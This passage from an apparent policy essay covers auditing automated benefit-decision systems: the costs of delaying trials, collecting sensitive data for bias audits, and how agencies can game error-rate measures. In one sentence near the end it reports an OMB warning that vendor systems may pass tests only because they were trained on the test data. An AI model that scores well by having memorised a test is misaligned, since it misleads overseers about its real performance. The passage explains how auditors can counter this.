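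Delay can do harm too. If a system would prevent 100 injuries a month, a six-month silent trial would allow 600 preventable injuries. This is a strong reason to keep trials short when the old process is dangerous and the new one has done well in tests. Sequential tests help because they let operators extend a good system to more people as soon as the evidence is sufficient. The argument for short trials is much weaker for a check that recovers money, since an agency can often collect a debt later, while a family that wrongly loses money may be unable to buy food now.

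Measuring error rates by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive data, which some people have good reason not to give to the agency that decides their cases. The original EU AI Act let providers use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but required them to limit access to it and delete it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the 2026 amendments allow this use more widely. An audit needs sensitive data for only a sample of people, and an independent body could hold it so that caseworkers never see it. The auditor should report that people who decline to take part may differ from those who agree. Auditors can measure error rates for many important subgroups without sensitive data, since an agency already knows who has four employers or no phone number.

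Agencies can also game any fixed measure. An agency with 100 wrongful stops among 50,000 checked claims has an error rate of 0.2%. If it adds 50,000 simple claims and makes no errors on them, the rate falls to 0.1%, but the same 100 people still go without their money. Publishing the number of wrongful stops beside the rate would expose this, but an agency could lower that number by checking fewer claims and missing more ineligible ones. OMB warns agencies about a similar problem with vendors, whose systems may do well on a test only because the developers trained them on the test data. An outside auditor can make both kinds of gaming harder by choosing cases at random after the decisions and by not telling the operator in advance which subgroups it will examine.
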